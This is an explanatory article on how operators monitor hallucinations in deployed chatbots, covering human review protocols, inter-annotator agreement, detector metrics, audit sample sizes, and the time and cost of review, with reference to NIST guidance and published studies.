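# Human review and anomaly detection for monitoring hallucinations in deployed language models

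## What is a hallucination in a deployed system, and why is it hard to notice?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a passage with probable next words. A chatbot is such a model used to answer people. A hallucination is content that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide to the hazards of chatbots for individual users, mentions a familiar example, fake court cases. Monitoring here means repeatedly measuring a system's outputs after it has gone into use. Hallucinations are hard to monitor because a false answer reads as fluently as a true one. Operators have two main ways to catch hallucinations. People can continually review a share of the live answers, and automated detectors can flag answers, or trends across many answers, that depart from a norm.

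### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classify hallucinations by what they conflict with, and a factual error conflicts with the world. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) gives an example from a real conversation. A user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy as an object has after being lifted to that height. The chatbot said no and added a paragraph of explanation that gave the same formula for both energies. The answer is wrong, because the energies are equal if air resistance is ignored, but it reads like a textbook explanation.

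A faithfulness error contradicts or goes beyond a document or conversation in the model's input. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a user gives a chatbot an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the chatbot writes in its summary that the regulator rejected it. Anyone with the article can catch this error without knowing anything about vaccines, whereas to catch the physics error, a reviewer has to know physics or look it up.

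An answer can be faithful to its source and still be factually wrong, as when a bank's chatbot correctly relays a fee from last year's price list. A true detail that appears nowhere in the supplied passages is still a faithfulness error. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test set for hallucination detectors in Korean finance, describes a field test of a deployed financial chatbot in which errors from outdated reference documents were classed separately from hallucinations. An operator who checked the same answers against current facts would have reported a different number of hallucinations.

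The vocabulary is also unsettled. Some researchers write of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations, categories that only roughly match these two types. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation". The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the word for both types: false content presented confidently, and output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements in the same context.

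### Why server logs and pre-release tests do not reveal the rate

Ordinary software monitoring checks how an answer was delivered by counting crashes, measuring delays and recording error codes. When a chatbot's answer is false, the server usually still returns a success code, the response time is normal, and the text has its usual length and grammar. The model also produces true and false sentences by the same process, predicting probable words. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) therefore judge, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), that the established tools for automated software and machine-learning monitoring cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

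The log doesn't include a correct answer to compare with the model's reply. Operators of some older prediction systems eventually get one (a loan is repaid or it is not), but a chatbot's operator may never learn whether a given reply was right. Users are poorly placed to judge, since they usually ask because they don't know the answer. Practitioners consulted by Rao and colleagues also said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A user who believes a false answer has no reason to be unhappy with it.

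Tests before release have a different weakness, because they measure the hallucination rate only on the test questions. Ren and colleagues point out that many test sets contain hallucinations that researchers told a model to produce, while others use ready-made questions that are simpler and more uniform than those real users ask. Their own set consists of 800 question-answer pairs from real conversations, and 31.4% of the pairs contained a hallucination. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and were heavily filtered, so this figure is not an estimate of today's rate. The variation across topics is a more durable finding, with the rate reaching 60.0% for mathematics and number problems. If users start asking more questions on hard topics, a service's hallucination rate can rise even if the model stays the same.

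*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also attempts a direct comparison and reports more hallucinations in conversations with real users than with simulated ones. It attributes this to the detailed requests real people make, such as for a specific weather forecast or a web address. But the real users labelled their own conversations, while outside annotators labelled the simulated ones, so part of the gap may come from differences in labelling.

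The Korean work by Cho and colleagues offers a rougher comparison. They had two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer their test questions. A judge model (a language model that assesses another model's output) found contradictory, unsupported or irrelevant content in 35 of 808 answers, about 4%. In the field test of the deployed chatbot, human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors. Inspectors examined 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The researchers extrapolate from this to a rate of about 21.9% for all 2,265 answers. The 224 include 11 cases where the chatbot wrongly refused to answer and 65 where it should have refused and did not. Without them the rate is about 14%, still more than three times the test figure. The systems and the judges both differed, so the gap does not measure what testing misses. The extrapolation also assumes that the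 434 cases were typical of the 960 and that the assessors missed no hallucinations in the other 1,305 answers. Still, the test result alone would have given an operator little warning of the rate in the field.

Hallucinations are also hard to notice because a system's answers can change. The same question can produce different answers, so a system may pass a test once and fail it on the next run. Operators keep updating the system after release, by replacing its documents or switching to a new version of the model.

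### What NIST has proposed

In its voluntary 2024 profile, NIST lists twelve risks of generative AI and suggests actions for each. For confabulation, it recommends that organisations verify the sources and citations in outputs, both before release and during ongoing monitoring, and evaluate performance in real-world conditions. It also recommends that they set up processes for post-deployment monitoring, check that these work, and keep a record of reported errors and near-misses. To find failed or unexpected outputs, it suggests active learning, in which a program selects the cases most worth a person's attention.

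These requests are sensible but general. None of them includes a sample size, a frequency or a tolerable error rate. The profile contains more concrete versions of the two remedies under other risks. NIST suggests labelling a fraction of live traffic by hand to measure denigrating content, and real-time monitoring with alerts to humans for content provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from. An operator could use both for hallucinations, but the profile does not include that suggestion.

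AI 800-4, which followed in March 2026, is a survey of difficulties and sets no requirements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. From this material Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operational: whether its infrastructure keeps up a consistent service;
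- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its output of high quality;
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws and directives;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

The introduction lists hallucination among the problems reported after deployment, but none of the six definitions mentions it. It would fit under functionality or human factors. An operator who watches only the operational category will miss it, for the reasons given above.

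Rao and colleagues report that human monitoring is hard to scale during rapid rollouts. The number of users and sites grows faster than the number of reviewers, and one paper they cite warns that people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring at all. Workshop participants wondered how human annotation should interact with a model acting as judge, and the list of open questions includes "how to balance and integrate automated monitoring and human-validated monitoring". Participants also complained that they lacked reference data for checking outputs and had no plan for responding to anomalies. These accounts from workshop notes and the literature show that practitioners find monitoring difficult, but they don't establish which combination of human and automated monitoring works.

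### Three aims and two remedies

The answer depends partly on what the operator wants. A hypothetical service might give 100,000 answers a day, of which 2%, or 2,000, contain a hallucination. The operator may want to stop these answers before users see them, find them afterwards, or estimate how many there are.

To stop bad answers before users see them, the system must check all 100,000 answers, each within the time a user will wait, and every good answer it blocks by mistake makes the service slightly worse. Finding bad answers afterwards allows hours or days for the work. The operator can still correct the record, warn a customer or repair a faulty document, but only for answers that a person or a program has examined.

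Estimating the hallucination rate requires a random audit sample, which is a set of outputs drawn at random for human review, regardless of what the detectors flag. The review doesn't have to be fast or cover every output. A random 500 of the day's answers would contain ten hallucinations on average, which is enough for a rough estimate but leaves about 1,990 other hallucinations unreviewed. The answers a detector flags may include many hallucinations, but reviewing only those answers doesn't show how many the detector missed.

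In human review, a person reads the question, the answer and any source documents, and labels the answer according to written rules. In the Korean field test, finance specialists did this with a shared rubric. A reviewer can follow a chain of reasoning, consult outside sources and notice kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers usually judge detectors against human labels, even though reviewers do not always agree with one another. Review takes so much labour that any large service can review only a small part of its traffic.

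Anomaly detection begins with a description of what is normal. A program then computes an anomaly score, which measures how far an output, or the model's internal state while producing it, is from that norm, and flags any score above a threshold. It can also score a daily average to catch a shift across all traffic that would not be visible in any single answer. "Detector" is a broader term for any automated method that scores how likely an output is to contain a hallucination, including methods that compare an answer with its source. Detectors can examine every answer. Anomaly detection in particular can miss hallucinations because it assumes that false answers look unusual, and a fluently repeated popular misconception may look entirely normal.

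### Measuring a detector

The base rate is the share of all outputs that contain a hallucination. The 2% used here is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and it is well below the rates in both the 2023 chats and the Korean field test. An operator has to measure the rate for their own system, and the result will depend on the users, the system and how hallucination is defined.

Suppose now that the operator runs a detector, also invented, over the day's answers, with this outcome:

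| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that the detector flags, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, here 4,900 of 98,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain a hallucination, here 1,600 of 6,500, or about 25%. A reviewer of the flagged outputs would find about three sound answers for every hallucinated one. That ratio would change with the base rate of hallucinations even if the detector stayed the same.

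High recall alone doesn't make a detector useful, since one that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. Cho and colleagues tested various language models as detectors on 404 sound and 404 hallucinated dialogues. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, caught 95.8% of the hallucinations, but its other scores imply a false positive rate of about 88%. In the running example, that would mean flagging some 87,000 sound answers a day. Qwen3-32B had a false positive rate of only about 6%, but its recall was 61.4%. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results illustrate the trade-off rather than the current state of the art.

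Many detectors give a score and leave the threshold to the operator. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so one detector has many possible pairs of recall and false positive rate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated output above a random sound one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors across test sets with different shares of hallucinations. But it averages over all thresholds, including those that no operator would choose because they would flag half the traffic. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ considerably at a false positive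 rate of 1%, which means 980 false alarms a day in the running example.

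## How do people review live outputs, and how reliable are they?

Human labels are the standard for evaluating detectors, so reviewers' mistakes carry over into every later measurement. A reviewer can miss a false statement or reject a true one. A review protocol is a fixed procedure for reducing these mistakes and measuring those that remain.

### The review protocol

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer, "You can return the kettle free of charge within 30 days, and we will refund your card within five working days."

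The operator first samples answers from the log, at random if the aim is to estimate the hallucination rate. With each answer it saves the question, the earlier conversation, the documents the system retrieved, the model version and the date, which matters because facts change. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters), journalists graded news answers from four AI assistants. The organisers told them to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, and hid the assistants' names so that opinions of a brand could not affect the grades. An operator comparing two versions of a model can likewise hide which version produced each answer, and should also hide any detector's score.

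A reviewer then splits the answer into claims that can be checked one at a time. The kettle answer contains four: the return is free, the limit is 30 days, the refund goes to the card, and it takes at most five working days. Without the split, three true claims can make a false one seem credible. A program can also do the splitting. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model lists the factual claims in an answer and checks them in batches of ten.

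The reported hallucination rate depends on the unit counted, so a rate per sentence is not comparable to a rate per answer. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked machine-written medical notes sentence by sentence and found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. But the sentences came from only 450 notes, so as many as 42% of the notes could have contained a hallucination.

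The reviewer checks each claim against the returns policy the chatbot was given or, for factual errors, against a reliable outside source. The reviewer also needs to open any source the answer cites, because it may not support the claim. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer cited a Radio France segment, but the link led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information. The answer also presented the segment, which was satire, as fact.

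The reviewer labels each claim according to a written guide. If the returns policy allows 14 days, the 30-day claim is a hallucination, and a serious one, because the customer may miss the deadline. If the policy promises a refund "to the original payment method", the guide has to specify whether "your card" is an error. Guides usually define levels of severity as well. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The journalists could choose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know", and an inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The "don't know" option keeps reviewers from guessing, and the journalists used it when rating the accuracy of 41 of 2,709 answers. The BBC and EBU have also published a companion toolkit with a detailed list of error types, including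 an over-confident tone. An operator could adapt this list.

A second reviewer labels the same answer without seeing the first reviewer's labels. If the two differ, a third person decides. In the medical study, the third person was a clinician with more than 20 years' experience. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes the same arrangement in a study where two paediatricians reviewed replies to patients and a third settled their differences.

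Finally, the operator logs the claim, the evidence, both reviewers' original labels and the final label. Even after the dispute is resolved, the operator needs the original labels to calculate how well the reviewers agreed.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of answers to which two reviewers give the same label. When hallucinations are rare, this share is high even for careless reviewers, because most answers are sound and both will usually say so. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

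κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall share of "hallucinated" labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two reviewers both read a random 500 of the day's 100,000 answers, with this result:

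| | Second reviewer: hallucinated | Second reviewer: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First reviewer: sound | 4 | 486 | 490 |
| Total | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The two reviewers agree on 492 of 500 answers, so p_o is 0.984. Each calls 2% of the answers hallucinated, so by chance they would both say "hallucinated" with probability 0.02 × 0.02 and both say "sound" with probability 0.98 × 0.98. The sum, p_e, is 0.9608. Kappa is therefore 0.0232 / 0.0392, or about 0.59. Although their raw agreement is 98.4%, the reviewers agree on only six of the 14 answers that either of them flagged.

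If half the answers had been hallucinated, the same 98.4% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.97. Operators should therefore be careful when comparing kappas from samples with very different base rates. A low kappa is often a sign of a vague guide, and reading the disputed answers will usually show which rule needs rewriting. A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers who share a misconception can agree on the same wrong label.

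### Trained experts

Experts can judge claims that other people would have to look up, and they know which errors matter. Asgari and colleagues paid 50 doctors £5 a note to review notes that language models had written from transcripts of consultations. Each doctor first had to complete training and answer a questionnaire correctly. The researchers ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts, and varied the prompts and the workflow. They used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, for most of the notes. The reviewers classed 84 of the 191 hallucinated sentences as major. Major hallucinations were most common in the section that sets out the plan for the patient, where a colleague may act on them directly.

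The 1.47% is an average over prompts that performed very differently. In one experiment, 25 notes contained nine hallucinations. In another, where the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, 25 notes contained 54. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47%, the same as this study's figure, to 61.6%. The researchers also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts and put those through the same review. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but left out less. A comparison like this can help an operator judge whether an error rate is acceptable.

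Two doctors read every note, but the study's main text gives no kappa, the usual measure of agreement, so a reader cannot tell how often they disagreed. This is the study's main weakness as a test of reviewers. Employees of Tortus AI wrote the paper, the company's own product supplied the first prompts tested, and its senior clinicians had the final say on disputed labels. Nothing suggests that the clinicians misused that authority, but an outside adjudicator would have made the low rate more convincing.

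The news study was much larger. In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. The answers came from the free versions of the assistants available in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations.

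These percentages all cover more than hallucinations. The 45% includes answers that lacked context or mixed opinion with fact, and EBU's examples of accuracy problems include outdated information as well as hallucinations. The rates also depend heavily on how serious an issue must be to count. On the general question about factual accuracy, the journalists marked 464 answers (17%) as having significant issues and another 840 (31%) as having some, so an operator who counted every inaccuracy would get a rate of 48%.

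Part of the difficulty lies in the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Two competent journalists could disagree about an answer to the Orbán question without either having made a mistake, and training them will not fully remove that kind of disagreement.

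To keep grading consistent, the organisers gave the journalists written and video briefings with examples of the boundaries between grades. Teams at each broadcaster then checked every significant issue for evidence and correct classification. This check was better at removing false alarms than at finding errors the first reader had missed, because it concentrated on answers already flagged. The methodology doesn't report how often the journalists agreed with each other. Each rated about 11 answers on average, which gave them little practice. Broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work. The 45% figure is good evidence that problems were common in 2025, but weaker evidence of how consistently experts can recognise them.

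### Crowd workers

Crowd workers, who are hired online and usually paid a fixed price for small tasks, cost less than doctors or journalists. The best-known comparison of crowd workers with software is *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest. It presented SAFE, a program in which a language model splits an answer into facts, searches Google for each and decides whether the results support it. Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that human annotators had labelled for an earlier study.

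SAFE and the annotators gave the same label for 72% of the facts. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 disagreements by hand and judged SAFE to be right in 76 and the annotators in 19. If those cases were typical, SAFE was right and the annotators wrong on about 21% of all the facts (76% of the disputed 28%), and the annotators were right and SAFE wrong on about 5%. Neither figure includes facts that both got wrong. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human labels.

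The comparison was not entirely fair to the annotators, who had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could search the whole web. An annotator who followed instructions could therefore be marked wrong about a true fact that was missing from Wikipedia. The researchers were also judging their own program. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a human label is correct by default. Developers have moved much of this work to software because it costs about one-twentieth as much as human annotation.

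A later check at OpenAI had a similar outcome. The company used a language model with web access to find errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and asked people to assess the same claims independently. The people and the model agreed on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the model tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The system card does not identify the people or give the number of disagreements OpenAI inspected.

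It also does not give the share of claims that each side called false, so the 75% agreement is hard to interpret. Kappa would be 0.5 if both called half the claims false, but only about 0.22 if both called a fifth of them false. The people also assessed only claims that the program had extracted, so the comparison could not reveal false statements that the program had overlooked.

### Users

Users check answers for free, and together they see every answer. The usual way to collect their reports is a thumbs-down button. In Slack, the workplace messaging service, users who press it under an answer from the built-in assistant can tick boxes for the kind of problem and choose to attach the conversation. Slack receives their last message even if they don't attach the conversation. Users can give feedback only if their organisation has enabled it, so some workplaces may send no reports even if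 errors are common there.

Users must also notice that something is wrong before they can report it. Slack advises users on its help page that unfamiliar information is probably a hallucination, because the assistant draws only on channels and messages they can already access. That advice is doubtful when someone is searching old messages for something they have never read, since a correct answer would also be unfamiliar.

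*Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false answers and separates three things that other researchers often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification is consulting another source, and reliance is using the answer in a decision. The distinction helps explain why user reports are so incomplete. A user can doubt an answer but rely on it anyway because checking takes too long, or can check it, find the error and not report it. Many people may not be sceptical in the first place. In a separate BBC survey that BBC/EBU cite, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. People may not act in line with the trust they report, but the survey gives little reason to expect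 widespread checking.

In the running example, suppose that users notice one in ten of the day's 2,000 hallucinations and report one in twenty of those they notice. The operator receives ten valid reports. If the number rises to 20, hallucinations may have doubled, or a news story about chatbot errors may have made users more alert. The operator cannot tell which from the reports alone. Users are also more likely to report errors that are easy to see, such as a dead link or a colleague's misspelled name. They may not report a wrong but believable fee until the bill arrives, and then they are more likely to file a complaint than press a thumbs-down button. Complaints are slower and rarer, but they often include evidence of what the error cost.

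Reports are more useful as leads, because an operator can investigate each one, look for similar answers and add the question to its tests. The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer default model in ChatGPT, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Such a test set is demanding because it consists of known failures. It may also overstate a new model's improvement, because it contains questions that an earlier model got wrong but leaves out the new model's own typical mistakes.

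### Do reviewers accept whatever sounds plausible?

A commentary on the legal and business website Mondaq argues that a human in the loop is often inadequate protection. It gives the example of a lawyer who asks an AI system for supporting cases and, being short of time, has little inclination to question a plausible list that confirms what they hoped to find. Its only data are court cases in which lawyers were caught making this mistake. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* lists the same confirmation bias among the habits of mind that make hallucinations more dangerous, along with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

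There is some evidence that reviewers miss errors. OpenAI's inspection suggests that people passed false claims that its program caught. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, about an eighth of the original level. The remaining share may well be larger for hallucinations, because they usually don't make a sentence read oddly, as misheard words often do. The same review describes simulation studies in which consequential errors persisted under controlled conditions. None of these results isolates the effect of time pressure, so they are weaker evidence for the commentary's explanation than for the claim that reviewers miss errors.

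In live pilots, clinicians did not simply approve the replies to patients that a language model had drafted. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, they seldom used the drafts and almost always needed to edit them before sending. But the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages, so many of the edits may have been cuts, and an edited message can still contain a false sentence.

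A person auditing a chatbot should also be less prone to confirmation bias than the lawyer, because the auditor did not ask the question, has no stake in the answer being right, and can examine it after the user has received it. But a reviewer with a quota of several hundred answers a day still has an incentive to approve fluent answers quickly.

The most common safeguard is blind double review, in which the second reader doesn't see the first one's labels. A second reader helps less when both readers miss the same errors, and plausible errors tend to fool everyone. If each reader misses 30% of hallucinations and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. But suppose a fifth of all hallucinations are so convincing that no reader catches them, and each reader independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each still misses 30%, but both now miss about 21%. Readers with different backgrounds,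 or with access to different sources, are less likely to miss the same errors.

Mandatory source lookup deals with plausibility more directly. Reviewers may not mark a claim as supported until they have recorded the passage that supports it, so a claim that merely sounds right stays unresolved. Software can speed up the lookup, as in the medical study, where the review screen highlighted the transcript sentences closest to the part of the note under review. But highlighting could mislead reviewers when the model has negated a clinically relevant fact, as it had in 56 of the 191 hallucinated sentences. The closest match for "the patient has no fever" may be the sentence in which the patient reports one, and a hurried reviewer could take that sentence as confirmation.

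An operator can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by mixing answers with known errors into the queue, without telling the reviewers which they are, and counting how many they catch. If they catch 70 of 100, their recall is about 70%, give or take nine percentage points. The operator should also include answers known to be sound to measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when hallucinations are rare. In the earlier random sample of 500 answers, ten of them hallucinated, a reviewer with 70% recall who wrongly flags 1% of sound answers would flag about 12, of which seven would be real hallucinations and five false alarms. That total is close to the true count of ten only because the five false alarms roughly offset the three missed hallucinations.

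With both error rates in hand, the operator can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here the flagged share is 2.38%, so the formula gives (0.0238 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01), or 2%. This result is sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. If the operator assumed 2% instead of 1%, the same flags would give a true rate of about 0.6%. The operator therefore needs either many answers known to be sound, to estimate the false positive rate precisely, or a second reader for every flagged answer, to remove the false alarms directly. The planted errors must also be as subtle as real ones. Errors taken from past complaints and audits are better than errors written for the purpose, but somebody has already noticed them once, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of them than of the hallucinations nobody has found.

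## How much can people read, and what does it cost?

A random audit sample of 400 of the day's 100,000 answers will contain about eight of the day's 2,000 hallucinations, or 0.4%. Reading a random share of the answers catches, on average, the same share of the hallucinations, so an operator who wanted to find half of them this way would have to pay people to read half of all answers.

### How precisely a sample measures the rate

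Another day's sample might contain five hallucinations, or twelve, even if the true rate stayed at 2%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson method suits rare events:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of sampled answers that reviewers label as hallucinated, n is the number of answers they read, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With eight hallucinations in 400 answers, the interval runs from 1.0% to 3.9%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 3.4%. It fails when reviewers find no hallucinations, because the interval then has zero width.

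The table shows what larger and smaller samples would achieve, assuming a true hallucination rate of 2% and five minutes of reading per answer.

| Answers read | Hallucinations found, on average | 95% interval at that count | Share of the day's hallucinations | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.1% | 8 |
| 400 | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 0.4% | 33 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 1.4% to 2.8% | 1.6% | 133 |
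| 6,400 | 128 | 1.7% to 2.4% | 6.4% | 533 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as much reading. The size of the service hardly matters, since 400 answers out of ten million would give almost the same interval as 400 out of 100,000. An operator can also pool a week of daily samples, which gives 2,800 answers and narrows the interval to between 1.5% and 2.6%, but this interval describes the week's average. None of these intervals accounts for reviewers' mistakes, and reading more answers does not remove them.

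Finding no hallucinations in a sample only puts an upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, the operator cannot rule out a rate near 1%, which is 1,000 hallucinations a day at a volume of 100,000 answers.

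How much people need to read depends on the decision. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent deployed by the company T-Tech. The company wanted fewer than 5% of reviewed conversation segments to contain a critical error, a category that includes more than hallucinations. Professional assessors read 722 segments and found a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. The whole interval is below 5%, so 722 segments were more than enough for that decision, but they would have been too few to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%.

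Detecting a change takes more reading than checking a generous limit. To compare two periods with true rates p₁ and p₂, the operator needs approximately this many answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real change of this size. By this formula, detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires about 3,800 answers per period, or nearly ten days of reading at 400 a day. By then the service will have produced more than 9,000 extra hallucinations. Detecting a doubling to 4% requires about 1,140 answers per period, or about three days of reading.

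Reviewers can detect large differences by reading far fewer conversations. Assessors at T-Tech found at least one error of some kind in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations and 25.9% of the older bot's. By the same formula, about 80 conversations from each would usually be enough to detect a gap that wide.

### How long a review takes

At five minutes each, reading 400 answers takes 33 hours, a full day's work for more than four people. Reading all 100,000 would take 1,042 reviewers eight hours each, or 8,333 hours in total. Because the service also runs at weekends, the operator would need nearly 1,460 employees on a 40-hour week, before allowing for holidays, training or second readers.

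Five minutes is an assumption, and measured times vary widely. The fastest were for short answers with the evidence at hand. For *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a test set of factual questions in four European languages, people checked about 350 claims an hour. The answers averaged fewer than 100 characters, and each question came with a Wikipedia page that contained the answer. At about four claims per answer, that is 44 seconds an answer.

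Checking longer answers against several web pages is much slower. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired three trained annotators through an annotation company to check 170 answers to questions about misleading claims from Japanese social media. Each answer contained 11.3 claims on average. An annotator needed about three minutes per claim, or roughly 35 minutes per answer. The three annotators spent 294 hours in total.

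Even that figure leaves out part of the work, since a program had already split the answers into claims and collected up to ten candidate pages for each. The researchers had also excluded PDF files because reading long documents would have cost too much. The evidence still did not settle 29% of the claims.

An operator could save time by checking only the claims that directly answer the user's question, which made up a quarter of all claims. At three minutes a claim, reading time would fall to about nine minutes per answer. But reviewers would miss 180 of the 250 claims that the annotators found to be false, because those were supporting details or irrelevant remarks.

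Experts do not necessarily take longer. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), physicians took about ten minutes to grade each machine-written summary of a patient's records. They scored nine qualities, including accuracy, organisation and stigmatising language, so checking only for hallucinations might be quicker. They also had the source records in front of them, whereas the Japanese annotators had to find the relevant passage among several web pages. Review time may therefore depend more on the number of claims and the ease of finding evidence than on the reviewer's profession.

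The next table applies these times to the running example, with one reader per answer.

| Basis | Time per answer | Hours for 400 answers | Eight-hour reviewers for all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, source supplied (Dentan and colleagues) | 44 seconds | 5 | 152 |
| Assumed time | 5 minutes | 33 | 1,042 |
| Physicians, records supplied (Croxford and colleagues) | 10 minutes | 67 | 2,083 |
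| Trained annotators, web pages supplied (Niwa and colleagues) | 35 minutes | 231 | about 7,200 |

Reading everything takes a large workforce even at the fastest rate, but many organisations could read a daily sample of 400 at any of the first three rates.

### What a review costs

Niwa and colleagues paid $2.50 per claim per annotator, or about $29 for one annotator to read one answer. At that price, reading 400 answers a day would cost about $11,500 a day. The price works out to roughly $50 per hour of annotation. At that hourly rate, 400 answers would cost about $1,700 a day if each took only the assumed five minutes.

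Simple labelling is far cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour. This came to 8.3 cents a label, enough to pay for about 25 seconds of work. That rate is a poor basis for budgeting hallucination review, because workers can usually judge a comment without looking anything up. The human labels in the SAFE comparison, at $4 an answer, are a closer guide for crowd work.

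Workers who charge less can also cost more overall if many of their responses are unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples in a task about whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to pay everyone but used only the responses of workers they judged reliable, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75, which was more than the crowd workers' initial price but less than their final cost.

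Expert review takes time beyond the work on each case. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes the oversight of an AI system that writes notes in electronic health records. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing and validating scoring rubrics, including onboarding and training. They reported a median of 18 minutes per case. Even if each of their 1,646 rubrics had taken that long, the total would have been about 494 hours, so an estimate based on the median would have covered little more than half the time. Writing rubrics is different work from checking answers, but an operator who trains specialists to review should expect similar overheads.

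Reviewers' pay depends on the arrangement. Doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues received £5 a note, and at that rate two readings of 400 notes would cost £4,000 a day. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said that qualified experts were hard to hire and that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost.

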